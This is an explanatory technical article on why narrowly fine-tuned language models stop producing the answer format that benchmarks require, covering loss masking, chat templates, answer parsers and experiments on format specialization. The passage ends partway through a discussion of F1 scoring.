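# Why language models lose the required answer format after narrow fine-tuning

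## What a fine-tuned model is asked to do and how its answers are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own dataset. In narrow fine-tuning, the dataset is small and contains only one kind of task, style or answer. Models sometimes score much lower on standard tests afterward. Part of the drop may be a real loss of knowledge, but part of it occurs because the replies are no longer in the format the test requires, so the scoring program finds no answer in them.

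An invented example illustrates the failure. A developer trains a model on a few thousand short texts of advice about household money. An evaluator then gives the model this question:

> Someone owes £500 on a credit card at 30 percent interest and receives a £500 bonus. What should they do with the bonus first?
> (A) Buy shares
> (B) Pay off the card
> (C) Put it in a savings account at 4 percent
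> (D) Spend it on a holiday
>
> Reply in the form "Answer: LETTER".

The model writes, "Pay off the card before doing anything else. At 30 percent the debt grows far faster than savings would, and the old monthly payment can then go towards an emergency fund." The advice is sound and repeats option B word for word, but the test marks it wrong because it doesn't include a letter.

The documentation for Hugging Face's training library, *SFT Trainer*, shows a milder case. After training on a varied set of conversations, a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B Base, is asked for the capital of France "in one word" and replies with a full sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The dataset is not narrow, so a lapse in format is not by itself evidence of narrow training.

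### Fine-tuning and the loss

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. A token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Pre-training applies this formula to an enormous body of text, while supervised fine-tuning applies it to examples the developer chose, usually pairs of a prompt and a desired reply. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the texts in the dataset, so if those are all advice paragraphs,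 it contains no term for whether the model can still write "Answer: B".

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A less resource-intensive method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The developer can remove the adapter to get the original model back. While the adapter is in place, it acts on every input, including inputs that look nothing like the training data, so the model's behaviour can change on those inputs even though the original weights are fixed.

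The developer also has to decide whether the loss should cover the prompt as well as the reply. The usual practice is prompt-loss masking, which sets the loss on prompt tokens to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reason: the model should learn to produce replies, and a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts. Masked text stays in the model's input and still influences the prediction of each reply token. If the prompt were left out of the data instead, the model would learn to produce the reply with no text before it.

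Developers can end up with either setting without much thought. Hugging Face's trainer computes the loss only on the completion when the data has separate prompt and completion fields. When the data is stored as a list of messages, it computes the loss on the whole conversation unless the developer turns on an option that restricts it to the assistant's messages. Developers can also choose which assistant turns to include in the loss. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a coding model by JetBrains. For the version that answers directly, JetBrains computed the loss on every assistant turn. For the version that reasons first, it computed the loss only on the last turn and its reasoning, and used the earlier turns as context.

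*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) reports on 525 models trained with separate loss weights between 0 and 1 for prompt and reply tokens, covering five base models, three datasets and 35 combinations of weights. The usual setting, which masks the prompt with a weight of 0 and gives the reply a weight of 1, never had the best average over five benchmarks in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. This is weak evidence against masking, because if all 35 combinations were equally good, any one of them would still miss first place in all 15 pairings about 65 percent of the time. The size of the gains is more informative, though it is uneven. The best combination beat the usual one by less than 5 percent in nine pairings and by between 10 and about 20 percent in the other six. These figures overstate the gains, because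 each compares a winner picked after the fact with a setting fixed in advance.

Smaller comparisons had similar results. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports two runs with the same model and the same 30,000 examples that differed only in masking. The average score was 39.4 with a loss on the full input and 38.7 with the prompt masked. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that the effect depends on the length of the training replies. When the replies were short, a small weight on the prompt (0.01 to 0.5) improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while a weight near 1 was better for tests that call for long answers. Narrow datasets often have short, uniform replies, so masking the prompt by default probably affects how models trained on them perform. Chatterjee and colleagues hypothesise that full weight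 on the reply encourages a model to memorise response patterns.

### What surrounds a question

A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens and continues it. The chat template turns the messages into that sequence, inserting special tokens, or role markers, that show which text comes from the system, the user and the assistant. The system prompt is text, usually at the start, that tells the model how to behave. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* points out that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers despite being built on the same base model, and that the wrong markers would make either perform drastically worse. The last marker opens the assistant's turn. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of replying.

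The full sequence for the money question could begin with a system marker, followed by "You advise students about money." A user marker then introduces an earlier remark, "My bonus arrives in June", and an assistant marker introduces the reply, "Then there is time to plan." A second user marker introduces the question with its four options and the instruction about the letter. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, and whatever the model writes next is its answer. In the table, the parts surrounding the question are removed one at a time.

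| Removed so far | What the model has to continue |
|---|---|
| Nothing | System prompt, earlier remark and reply, then the question, options and instruction, all with role markers |
| System prompt | Earlier remark and reply, then the question, options and instruction, all with role markers |
| System prompt and earlier turn | "Someone owes £500 on a credit card …", the options and the instruction, between a user marker and an assistant marker |
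| System prompt, earlier turn and role markers | The same words as plain text, with no sign of who wrote them or whose turn comes next |

Conversational context is all the material that drops out between the top row and the bottom, including supplied documents such as a card statement pasted above the question. A bare prompt is a test question given alone, with at most a short instruction on how to answer, as in the last two rows. The evaluator chooses separately whether to enclose it in role markers. In lm-evaluation-harness, a common open-source program for running benchmarks, the template and the system prompt are both command-line options, according to its *Chat Templates* documentation. Two evaluators can therefore give the same model different text for the same questions.

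Training data can lose its context in the same way. A context-stripped subset is a set of training examples missing some or all of their conversational context. Sometimes the file layout alone is the cause. If a developer stores a piece of advice as a conversation, with a user's question and an assistant's reply, the Hugging Face trainer applies the chat template automatically. But the developer can also store the advice alone in a plain text field, as in the invented example, and the model then trains on paragraphs with no question, instruction or role marker. In other cases only part of the context is missing, for example when the examples keep their questions and markers but lack the system prompt that accompanies every question in normal use.

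### From a reply to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. An evaluator can score such a test by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer choices, without reading a reply, or can let the model write and then extract its choice from the text. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) reports that most evaluators now have models write freely before they choose, which raises accuracy but makes the choice harder to extract.

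The program that does the extracting is the parser. It usually relies on a regular expression, a formal description of a text pattern, such as "The answer is" followed by a number. lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* lays out the sequence: the harness stores the raw replies, a filter extracts an answer from each, and a scorer compares that answer with the correct one. Written as a formula, with $r_i$ for the reply to question $i$, $a_i$ for the correct answer and $g$ for the parser,

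$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,g(r_i) = a_i\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. When the parser finds no pattern, $g(r_i)$ is empty and matches no answer, so the question adds nothing to the score.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes one parser in unusual detail. The team tested chat models on multiple-choice questions about computer security, with no system prompt, no worked examples and a short instruction to reply in the form "Answer: LETTER". Their parser first searches for the word "answer", a colon and a letter from A to D. If that fails, it flags the reply as misformatted and tries looser patterns, which are "answer is" with a letter, a capital letter standing alone, and "option" with a letter. The advice about the credit card matches none of them.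 Loose patterns can also match text that wasn't meant as an answer. If the parser searches the whole reply for a lone capital, it would read a paragraph that begins "A debt at 30 percent" as choosing option A.

Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), marks a reply without the required pattern as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator. The log gives the reason as "invalid_response_format". If a grader, a second model that marks the replies, returns an unreadable verdict, Inspect leaves that question out of the average. This distinction is sensible because the test asked the model for a certain format, whereas a faulty grader is a fault in the measurement. Excluding unreadable replies would also raise the score of a model that rambled whenever a question was hard. However, the headline accuracy combines wrong answers with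 misformatted ones, and readers rarely see the log that distinguishes them.

The same reply can pass or fail depending on the scorer. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* includes one method that accepts a reply if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, and another that requires the whole reply to equal the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Paris", the reply "The capital of France is Paris" passes under the first method but fails under the second. Instructions also vary in strictness. The MMLU prompt in Inspect Evals' *MMLU* requires the entire reply to be "ANSWER:" and a letter, which rules out even a sentence of explanation.

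Evaluators have also seen this in models that had no narrow fine-tuning. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Claude 3 answered in complete sentences where the worked examples in the prompt called for a single letter. The evaluators added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Kojic and colleagues saw a more severe case while training their coding model to handle long inputs. It scored close to zero on the question-answering parts of one benchmark but normally on the retrieval parts. They found that the model was writing more questions in the same style instead of answering, and the scorer had marked every such reply wrong. They attributed the low scores to the prompt format, not a lack of ability.

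### Format and knowledge

The credit-card example raises the questions of why the model loses the required format and whether it also loses the knowledge needed to answer. The format instruction was in the prompt, and the model could presumably follow it before it was fine-tuned on the advice texts. The reply in the example contains the right option, but a model that had forgotten the answer could write an equally fluent paragraph and get the same accuracy score. Researchers call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the underlying knowledge is still stored and recoverable.

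A complete experiment would train two copies of a model on the same material, one with its conversational context and one without. It would then give both the same bare prompts and report separately how many replies had a readable answer and how many of those answers were right. The available studies each cover only some of these steps. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the loss over hundreds of models, but they used general instruction data and compared benchmark scores. Kojic and colleagues traced a near-zero score to format, but their model was being trained to read long documents. Arguing that training data without conversational context is linked to lost formats therefore requires combining results from different models, datasets and tests.

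## How uniform training answers replace the required answer format

When every training answer has the same form, a model can start to use that form even on prompts that ask for another one. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) called this format specialization in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. By format they mean whatever the answers in a dataset have in common, such as their language, usual length, style, punctuation or capital letters. The household-money texts therefore have a format too, although nobody designed one. They are all short prose paragraphs that begin directly with the advice.

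*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) classifies format specialization as a kind of forgetting that often starts early and may leave deeper knowledge intact. Format specialization differs from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same task. A model with format specialization may do very well on new questions of the kind it trained on but still answer every other kind in the wrong format.

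### What the examples have in common

Suppose a dataset asks whether one sentence follows from another, and every answer is the single token "True" or "False". Let $F$ stand for that pair of tokens. The loss on the correct answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then splits exactly into two terms:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(F \mid x) - \log p(y \mid F, x)$$

The first term depends on how much probability the model gives to the two permitted answers together, and the second on how well it chooses between them. If the model initially gives the pair 1 percent of its probability, split evenly, the first term adds about 4.6 to the loss and the second about 0.7. All the examples lower the first term in the same way, by moving probability to $F$, but some push the choice towards "True" and others towards "False", depending on the sentences.

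Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. In a toy case, the gradient of example $i$ is

$$g_i = f + c_i$$

where $f$ is the part that all examples share and $c_i$ is the part specific to one example's content. Let both have length 1, let every $c_i$ be at right angles to $f$, and let the content parts point in independent random directions. For a single example, the cosine between $g_i$ and $f$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so form and content have equal influence. In a batch of 64, the content parts mostly cancel, and their average has a length of only about $1/\sqrt{64} = 1/8$. The cosine between the average gradient and $f$ is then

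$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/64}} \approx 0.99$$

The weights therefore move almost entirely toward the form the training answers share. The toy case is exaggerated, because if the content parts cancelled completely, the model would learn nothing about which sentences follow from which. In a real dataset, some of the content signal survives the averaging, but it is weaker than the form signal at first and takes longer to learn.

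The change also affects prompts unlike those in the dataset. Training can lower the first term by making "True" and "False" more likely for every prompt, and nothing in the loss penalises this. The opening of a reply then influences the rest, so if the reply to the credit-card question begins with "Pay" instead of "Answer", the most likely continuation is more advice.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports signs of a change that doesn't depend on the prompt. The study compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads, with those of the original models. The activations differed in a consistent direction even on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it while a model wrote, the text resembled the model's training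 data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks. Ordinary replies may show a weaker effect because they lack this amplification. However, removing the difference made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, which is consistent with all the training examples pushing the model in a shared direction. The results also suggest that what the examples share can include subject matter as well as form.

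### The true-or-false experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. It had not gone through instruction tuning, the broad fine-tuning on instructions and replies that turns a base model into a chat model. They trained all its weights on RTE, a dataset of 2,490 sentence pairs with "True" or "False" as the answer, and tested it on other tasks during training. Each test prompt included a worked example that showed the required answer format.

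After 300 steps of fine-tuning, or nearly eight passes through the data, 90 percent of the model's outputs on the trivia test TriviaQA were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99 percent of its outputs on English-to-German translation were also "True" or "False". The fine-tuned model also wrote "True" when asked to summarise a news report about a Grand Prix.

The researchers trained a second copy on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice dataset in which every answer is a letter from A to D. The table compares the two copies with the original model. Each test has its own scoring scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

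| Test | Required answer | Original model | After true/false training | After A–D training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | A name or short phrase | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| English to German | A German sentence | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| XSum | A one-sentence summary | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CB | "True", "False" or "Neither" | 46.43 | 73.21 | 0.00 |
| WiC | "True" or "False" | 49.69 | 50.00 | 0.00 |

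The original model was already poor at translation and summarisation, so its drops to zero there are small. CB and WiC give clearer evidence. The CB score rose 27 points when the answers matched the training form and fell to zero when they didn't. WiC has only two possible answers, and the original model did no better than chance on it. Lost knowledge would have left the score near 50, so a score of zero almost certainly means the model had stopped writing "True" or "False".

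To separate form from content, Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled the RTE labels. The answers were still all "True" or "False" but were now unrelated to the sentences, so the dataset could teach the form but not the task. They then compared the gradients for the same inputs with real and shuffled labels. At the start of training, the cosine similarity between the gradients was close to 1, so the model's first step would have been almost the same with shuffled labels. After 400 steps, when nearly all outputs had the new form, the similarity was about 0.2. By then the form contributed little to the loss, and using the correct labels changed the gradient.

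Two variations show that variety in the training answers matters more than added context in the prompts. In one, Wang and colleagues added a worked true-or-false example to every training prompt. The answers stayed as uniform as before, and the TriviaQA score still fell to 0.03. In the other, they mixed the true-or-false data with English-to-French translation, and the score fell only from 17.58 to 15.76. Summarisation and German translation scores still dropped below 1, so two answer forms were far from enough to protect every task. The paper's remedy, ProMoT, first trains a removable prompt to learn the training format.

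The way training steps add up may explain why the change is so fast. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar with six interchangeable ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped writing the other three, but could still use them when they appeared in a prompt. The models' internal representations of these unused forms stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps.

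Adam, a common optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, $\eta$, at each step. If successive updates point the same way, the weight moves $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but if their signs are random, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. A distance that takes 100 steps in a steady direction would therefore take about 10,000 steps of random movement. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, the time until the outputs changed scaled with $1/\eta$, as expected for updates in a steady direction. The time until the representations changed scaled with $1/\eta^2$, as expected for random updates.

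A similar order of events occurred in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. In two small coding models fine-tuned on a single style of indentation or string formatting, this delay appeared only in some cases.

### Varied subjects, one answer form

The mT5 experiments used one task at a time, so they don't show whether training on a wider range of tasks would prevent the problem. In *ALERT*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OPT, a base model from Meta, on ten reasoning datasets ranging from arithmetic to common sense. They trained one version on answers alone and another on answers with explanations, then tested both on 20 other datasets with five prompt templates, most of which asked for a short explanation or showed one in the worked examples.

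The version of OPT trained on answers alone was worse than the original at following the pattern of the worked examples, such as "the answer is … because …", and its scores varied more across templates. The version trained with explanations followed the patterns about as well as the original. Training on ten datasets evidently did not provide enough variety when none of the answers included an explanation.

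The scoring rule also changed the ranking. When a reply had to match the correct answer exactly, the version trained on answers alone scored below the original OPT. When Yu and colleagues ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, it scored above the original. Fine-tuning had improved the answers but made their form less reliable, so the improvement did not show under the strict rule. However, the relaxed rule ignores only small differences in form.

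A later experiment tested a chat model on new tasks and new answer formats separately. *IP-Dialog* (2025), a study of how well dialogue systems adapt to what they can infer about a user, fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 10,790 examples. A version trained without three of the tasks still did well on them, because it had learned their answer formats from other tasks. A version trained without binary-choice questions did much worse on those questions and tended to answer them in formats from its training data.

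### Fixed habits in instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning uses far more varied data, but its replies still share features such as polite openings, headings and numbered lists, so it might produce a milder form of the same habit. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) added small restrictions to 40 ordinary questions, for example "Do not use any commas in your response." In side-by-side comparisons across seven instruction-tuned models, judge models rated the restricted replies 14 to 48 percent less comprehensive on average than unrestricted ones. Banning commas shortened the average reply of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 685 tokens to 297. In a smaller check on three models, only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted replies also appeared in the restricted ones.

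The models usually obeyed the restriction but lost content, which is almost the reverse of the failure in the credit-card example. In both cases, training seems to have tied content to a habitual form. The opening words appear especially important. When the researchers told Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to leave out openers such as "Certainly!" and start with the substance, its replies shrank from 448 words to 113.

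Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the fragility to instruction tuning, because the corresponding base models lost much less comprehensiveness on average across eight restrictions.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7% | −48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% |

The case is strong for Qwen and weaker for Llama and Mistral. Banning the word "the" lowered the base Llama model's score by 23 percent and the instruction-tuned version's by 24 percent. For Mistral, the base model's score fell by 24 percent and the tuned model's by 20 percent. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unrestricted replies scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. The paper's compliance rates cover only instruction-tuned models, and a base model that kept using commas despite a comma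 ban would have lost nothing from it.

The team also checked whether the models could write fuller replies under a restriction. Three models first answered freely and then rewrote their answers without commas or without the word "the".

| Model | Length kept when the restriction came with the question | Length kept when the model answered first and then rewrote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 49% | 96% |
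| Mistral | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen | 13% | 59% |

The comparison favours rewriting, because the second prompt supplied a full draft and told the model to stay comprehensive. It also measures length, not quality. Still, it shows that long replies were possible under the restrictions, although Qwen kept only 40 percent of the length when it had to avoid commas.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the problem a planning failure, partly because they could predict a reply's length before the model started writing it. A linear probe, a simple statistical model fitted to the activations at the end of the prompt, explained 51 to 94 percent of the variation in length. Part of this result is unsurprising because the researchers pooled prompts with and without restrictions. A probe that only detected the restriction would predict length well wherever restrictions made replies much shorter.

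### From mT5 to current chat models

The mT5 result is an extreme case because the model had no instruction tuning and its training answers were one word long. In the same paper, mT5's TriviaQA score fell from 17.58 to 0.03 after training on English-to-French translation. The score of PaLM 8B, which has the decoder-only design of most current chat models, fell only from 44.69 to 37.09. However, PaLM's score on English-to-German translation fell from 23.85 to 3.77. In the paper's samples from mT5, the model trained on French answered a request for German in French.

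*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) tested a setup closer to current practice, fine-tuning three small chat models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from either engineering or biomedical texts. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions. After 300 steps, the median reply on IFEval, a test of following instructions, had shrunk from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The pass rate fell by 11 points on instructions about length, but by 55 points or more on those about structure or specific content, such as a required format or ending.

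The models' MMLU scores, calculated from the probabilities of the answer options, changed by only 0.4 points on average. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that required written replies, the share of replies with no readable answer rose from 6 to 45 percent. The counts below combine all three models and both subjects.

| Replies on BIG-Bench Hard | Original models | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
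|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and correct | 1,154 | 571 | 1,041 |
| Readable and wrong | 370 | 328 | 390 |
| No readable answer | 96 | 721 | 189 |

Format errors account for a large part of the drop in accuracy, but perhaps not all of it. Among the readable replies, 76 percent were correct before full fine-tuning and 64 percent afterwards. Very short replies leave little room for working through a problem, which could explain some of that difference, and the replies that stayed readable may not have been representative. The LoRA models kept the format much better, but they gained only about a third as much on the new facts as full fine-tuning did, so they may have changed less because they learned less.

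The effect also varies between models with similar training. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) took models that normally write out their reasoning and fine-tuned them on data that contained only final answers. When the data left out the reasoning markers, Llama-R1-8B produced valid reasoning on only 58 percent of problems in a mathematics test, while Nemotron-7B still did so on nearly all.

Current chat models can still take on the form of their training answers, though less completely than mT5 did. Shi and colleagues saw this even when they used the models' own chat templates and put a question before every answer, so the effect does not require missing context. Their models had only about 4 billion parameters, and they leave open how strong the effect would be in larger models.

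## What happens when templates, instructions or surrounding text are left out of training

Models can lose the required format even when no context is missing from training, but leaving context out could still make the failure more likely or more severe. No experiment found so far fully compares training with and without conversational context. The closest experiments remove one kind of context at a time, and several measure something other than format.

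### The same problems in five templates

The closest match comes from safety research. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a separate version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with each of five templates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, then tested each version under all five. The plainest template has no role markers and almost no added words. Another adds the standard wording of Alpaca, an early instruction dataset, also without role markers. The other three use Llama's role markers alone, with the Alpaca wording, or with an instruction in the system prompt to give helpful and safe answers.

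The table gives the percentage of problems on which the answer exactly matched the correct one. The scores for the trained versions are averages over three runs.

| Training template | Test: plain text | Test: Alpaca wording | Test: role markers | Test: markers and Alpaca wording | Test: markers and system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 20.6 | 6.5 |
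| Plain text | 33.0 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Alpaca wording | 6.1 | 34.0 | 21.3 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Role markers | 25.1 | 20.8 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Markers and Alpaca wording | 7.5 | 32.5 | 15.6 | 33.1 | 21.8 |
| Markers and system prompt | 20.9 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 33.5 |

When the test used the training template, all five versions scored between 33 and 34 percent, so leaving out the markers did not stop the model from learning the task. The version trained on plain text did best by a wide margin on plain-text prompts. The two versions trained with the Alpaca wording scored 6 and 7 percent on those prompts, less than half the original model's score. In this experiment, the low scores came from a mismatch between the training and test prompts.

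The version trained on plain text also did fairly well on fuller prompts. It averaged 27.4 percent across the four templates it had not trained on. On the same measure, the version trained with a system prompt scored 28.2 percent and the two Alpaca versions scored about 20 percent.

These results apply less directly to the household-money example, where the test asks for a different kind of answer from the one in the training data. Lyu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of maths problem, and their exact-match scores don't distinguish wrong sums from answers in the wrong form. Even so, the Alpaca version solved 34 percent of the problems in its own template and 6 percent in plain text with the same weights, so it must have kept the ability to solve many of the problems it failed in plain text.

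The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo was less clear. After training with markers and the Alpaca wording, it scored 58.8 percent on prompts with markers alone, compared with 71.1 percent before fine-tuning. But it scored only 60.9 percent with the template used in training, so the mismatch between training and test prompts accounts for little of the drop.

### System prompts and earlier turns

Two of the Llama templates differ only in whether they include a system prompt. When the test included the system prompt, the model trained with it scored 33.5 percent and the model trained without it scored 30.0 percent. When the test left it out, the model trained with it scored 31.6 percent and the model trained without it scored 33.4 percent. The corresponding gaps for GPT-3.5 Turbo were under 2 points. The original Llama model was far more sensitive to the system prompt, which cut its score from 20.3 to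 6.5 percent.

Lyu and colleagues also trained Llama on OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions and replies, and tested it on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the easier part of ARC, the version trained without the system prompt scored about 66 percent whether or not the prompt was included in the test. The version trained with the system prompt scored 58 percent when tested without it and 53 percent when tested with it. Leaving the system prompt out of training therefore helped in a case where the training data and the test differ in kind, which is closer to the credit-card example. The result comes from a single run, though, and OpenOrca is not a narrow dataset.

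The system prompt in these experiments gives general advice about being helpful and safe. A system prompt that sets the answer format, such as "Reply only in JSON", could matter more, because a model trained without it would never see the instruction alongside the form it requires. No ablation of that kind has turned up. (An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect.)

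There is even less evidence on earlier turns. In one variation, Lyu and colleagues put a fixed exchange before every maths problem, in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant responds safely. On prompts without the exchange, the version trained with it scored 27.6 percent and the version trained without it scored 33.4 percent. On prompts with the exchange, the scores were 30.2 and 28.9 percent respectively. Once again, each version did better on the kind of prompt it had trained on. However, an identical exchange unrelated to the question works more like a system prompt than a conversation. In a real conversation, the question may depend on earlier turns, as when a user mentions a June bonus and later asks what to do with "it". No study found so far removes real earlier turns from a training set and then tests bare prompts.

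### Training without a chat template

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) directly links lost instruction-following to a missing chat template. The researchers taught 150 invented facts to eight instruction-tuned models from four families. The training examples were short statements, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", with ten paraphrases of each fact. Like the household-money texts, these examples contained no questions. In the tests, the models had to reason about a question and put the final answer inside a pair of tags.

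The team first trained on the sentences as plain text. They report that this "strongly degraded models' instruction-following ability" but give no figures. In the version they adopted, they applied the chat template and presented each sentence as a user message, with no assistant turn. They also tried a question-and-answer version, in which the user asked how two things were related, the assistant replied with the training sentence, and the loss covered only the reply. This version "likewise failed to yield strong results", which could mean that the models learned the facts poorly, followed instructions poorly, or both.

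The user-message version may have worked because the loss covered only words in the user's turn. Training did not reward the model for writing a flat statement after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the way it answers may have changed less. In the question-and-answer version, all of the loss fell on the assistant's reply, which was always a single statement. This explanation would also fit the account of format specialization in the true-or-false experiments, but Davidson and colleagues did not test it, and the template was not their only safeguard. They also chose learning rates and batch sizes for each model while tracking the share of valid answers, and they checked accuracy on questions about real facts. With these settings, that accuracy stayed close to its level before training.

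Some of a model's difficulty with raw prompts can predate fine-tuning. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) compared raw text prompts with the models' own chat templates in a résumé-screening task. The chat template raised a validity score for the screening decisions from 0.62 to 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.29 to 0.58 for Gemma-2-2B. An evaluator who tested a fine-tuned model on raw prompts without also testing the original chat model could mistake an existing weakness for an effect of the new training.

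Models sometimes score higher without their own chat template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the chat template lowered accuracy for all six models on a sample of 200 maths questions. *CaLLM* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 averaged 0.21 on one set of eight tasks in its own chat format and 0.31 in the Alpaca template, with the largest gaps on tasks that call for structured output. On a second set of 19 tasks, the two formats had nearly the same average. The only safe baseline is therefore the original model's score on the same prompt.

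Training data can include plenty of surrounding text but leave out a particular style of prompt. Kojic and colleagues deliberately kept prompts in one benchmark's question-answering style out of their coding model's long-text training data, because they reasoned that adding them would optimise for the benchmark instead of the underlying skill. The model scored near zero on that benchmark and wrote more questions instead of answering the ones it was given. The omission may have contributed to the score, but confirming this would require training a model with those prompts.

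### Supplied documents

When a dataset is built from documents, a developer can train on each question together with its source text or on the question alone. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, compared these options using 150 Wikipedia articles. For each article, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote twelve question-and-answer pairs. Eight went into training, and four were reserved for testing. The team then trained a separate LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each article under each of five conditions:

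- **Natural:** the questions appeared with the original article.
- **Style-normalized:** the questions appeared with a rewrite of the article in neutral prose.
- **Synthetic:** the questions appeared with a short template containing a definition and six facts from the article.
- **No context:** the questions appeared without any article text.
- **Swapped:** the questions appeared with a different article, which did not contain the answers.

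All five conditions used the same instruction to answer from the information provided, and none used Llama's chat template. The team tested the adapters in three ways. The open-book test supplied an article with the question, and the closed-book test gave the question alone in the training format. The fill-in-the-blank test, which used a form no adapter had trained on, restated the same facts as sentences with a gap, again without the article.

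| Training condition | Closed-book F1 | Fill-in-the-blank recall, compared with the original model | Open-book F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.320 | – | 0.504 |
| No context | 0.426 | −0.132 | 0.773 |
| Swapped | 0.456 | −0.028 | 0.424 |
| Synthetic | 0.443 | +0.034 | 0.649 |
| Natural | 0.399 | +0.094 | 0.822 |
| Style-normalized | 0.419 | +0.097 | 0.708 |

The no-context adapters scored higher than the original model on questions in the familiar form, but lower when the same facts were tested with fill-in-the-blank sentences. The closed-book gain probably reflects the form of the answers more than knowledge, because these adapters were trained without the article and the test questions were not among their eight training questions. The swapped adapters, which were trained with an unrelated article, had the highest closed-book score.

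The scoring rule helps explain how this can happen. F1 combines precision, $P$, the share of words in the reply that also appear in the correct answer, with recall, $R$, the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the reply:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

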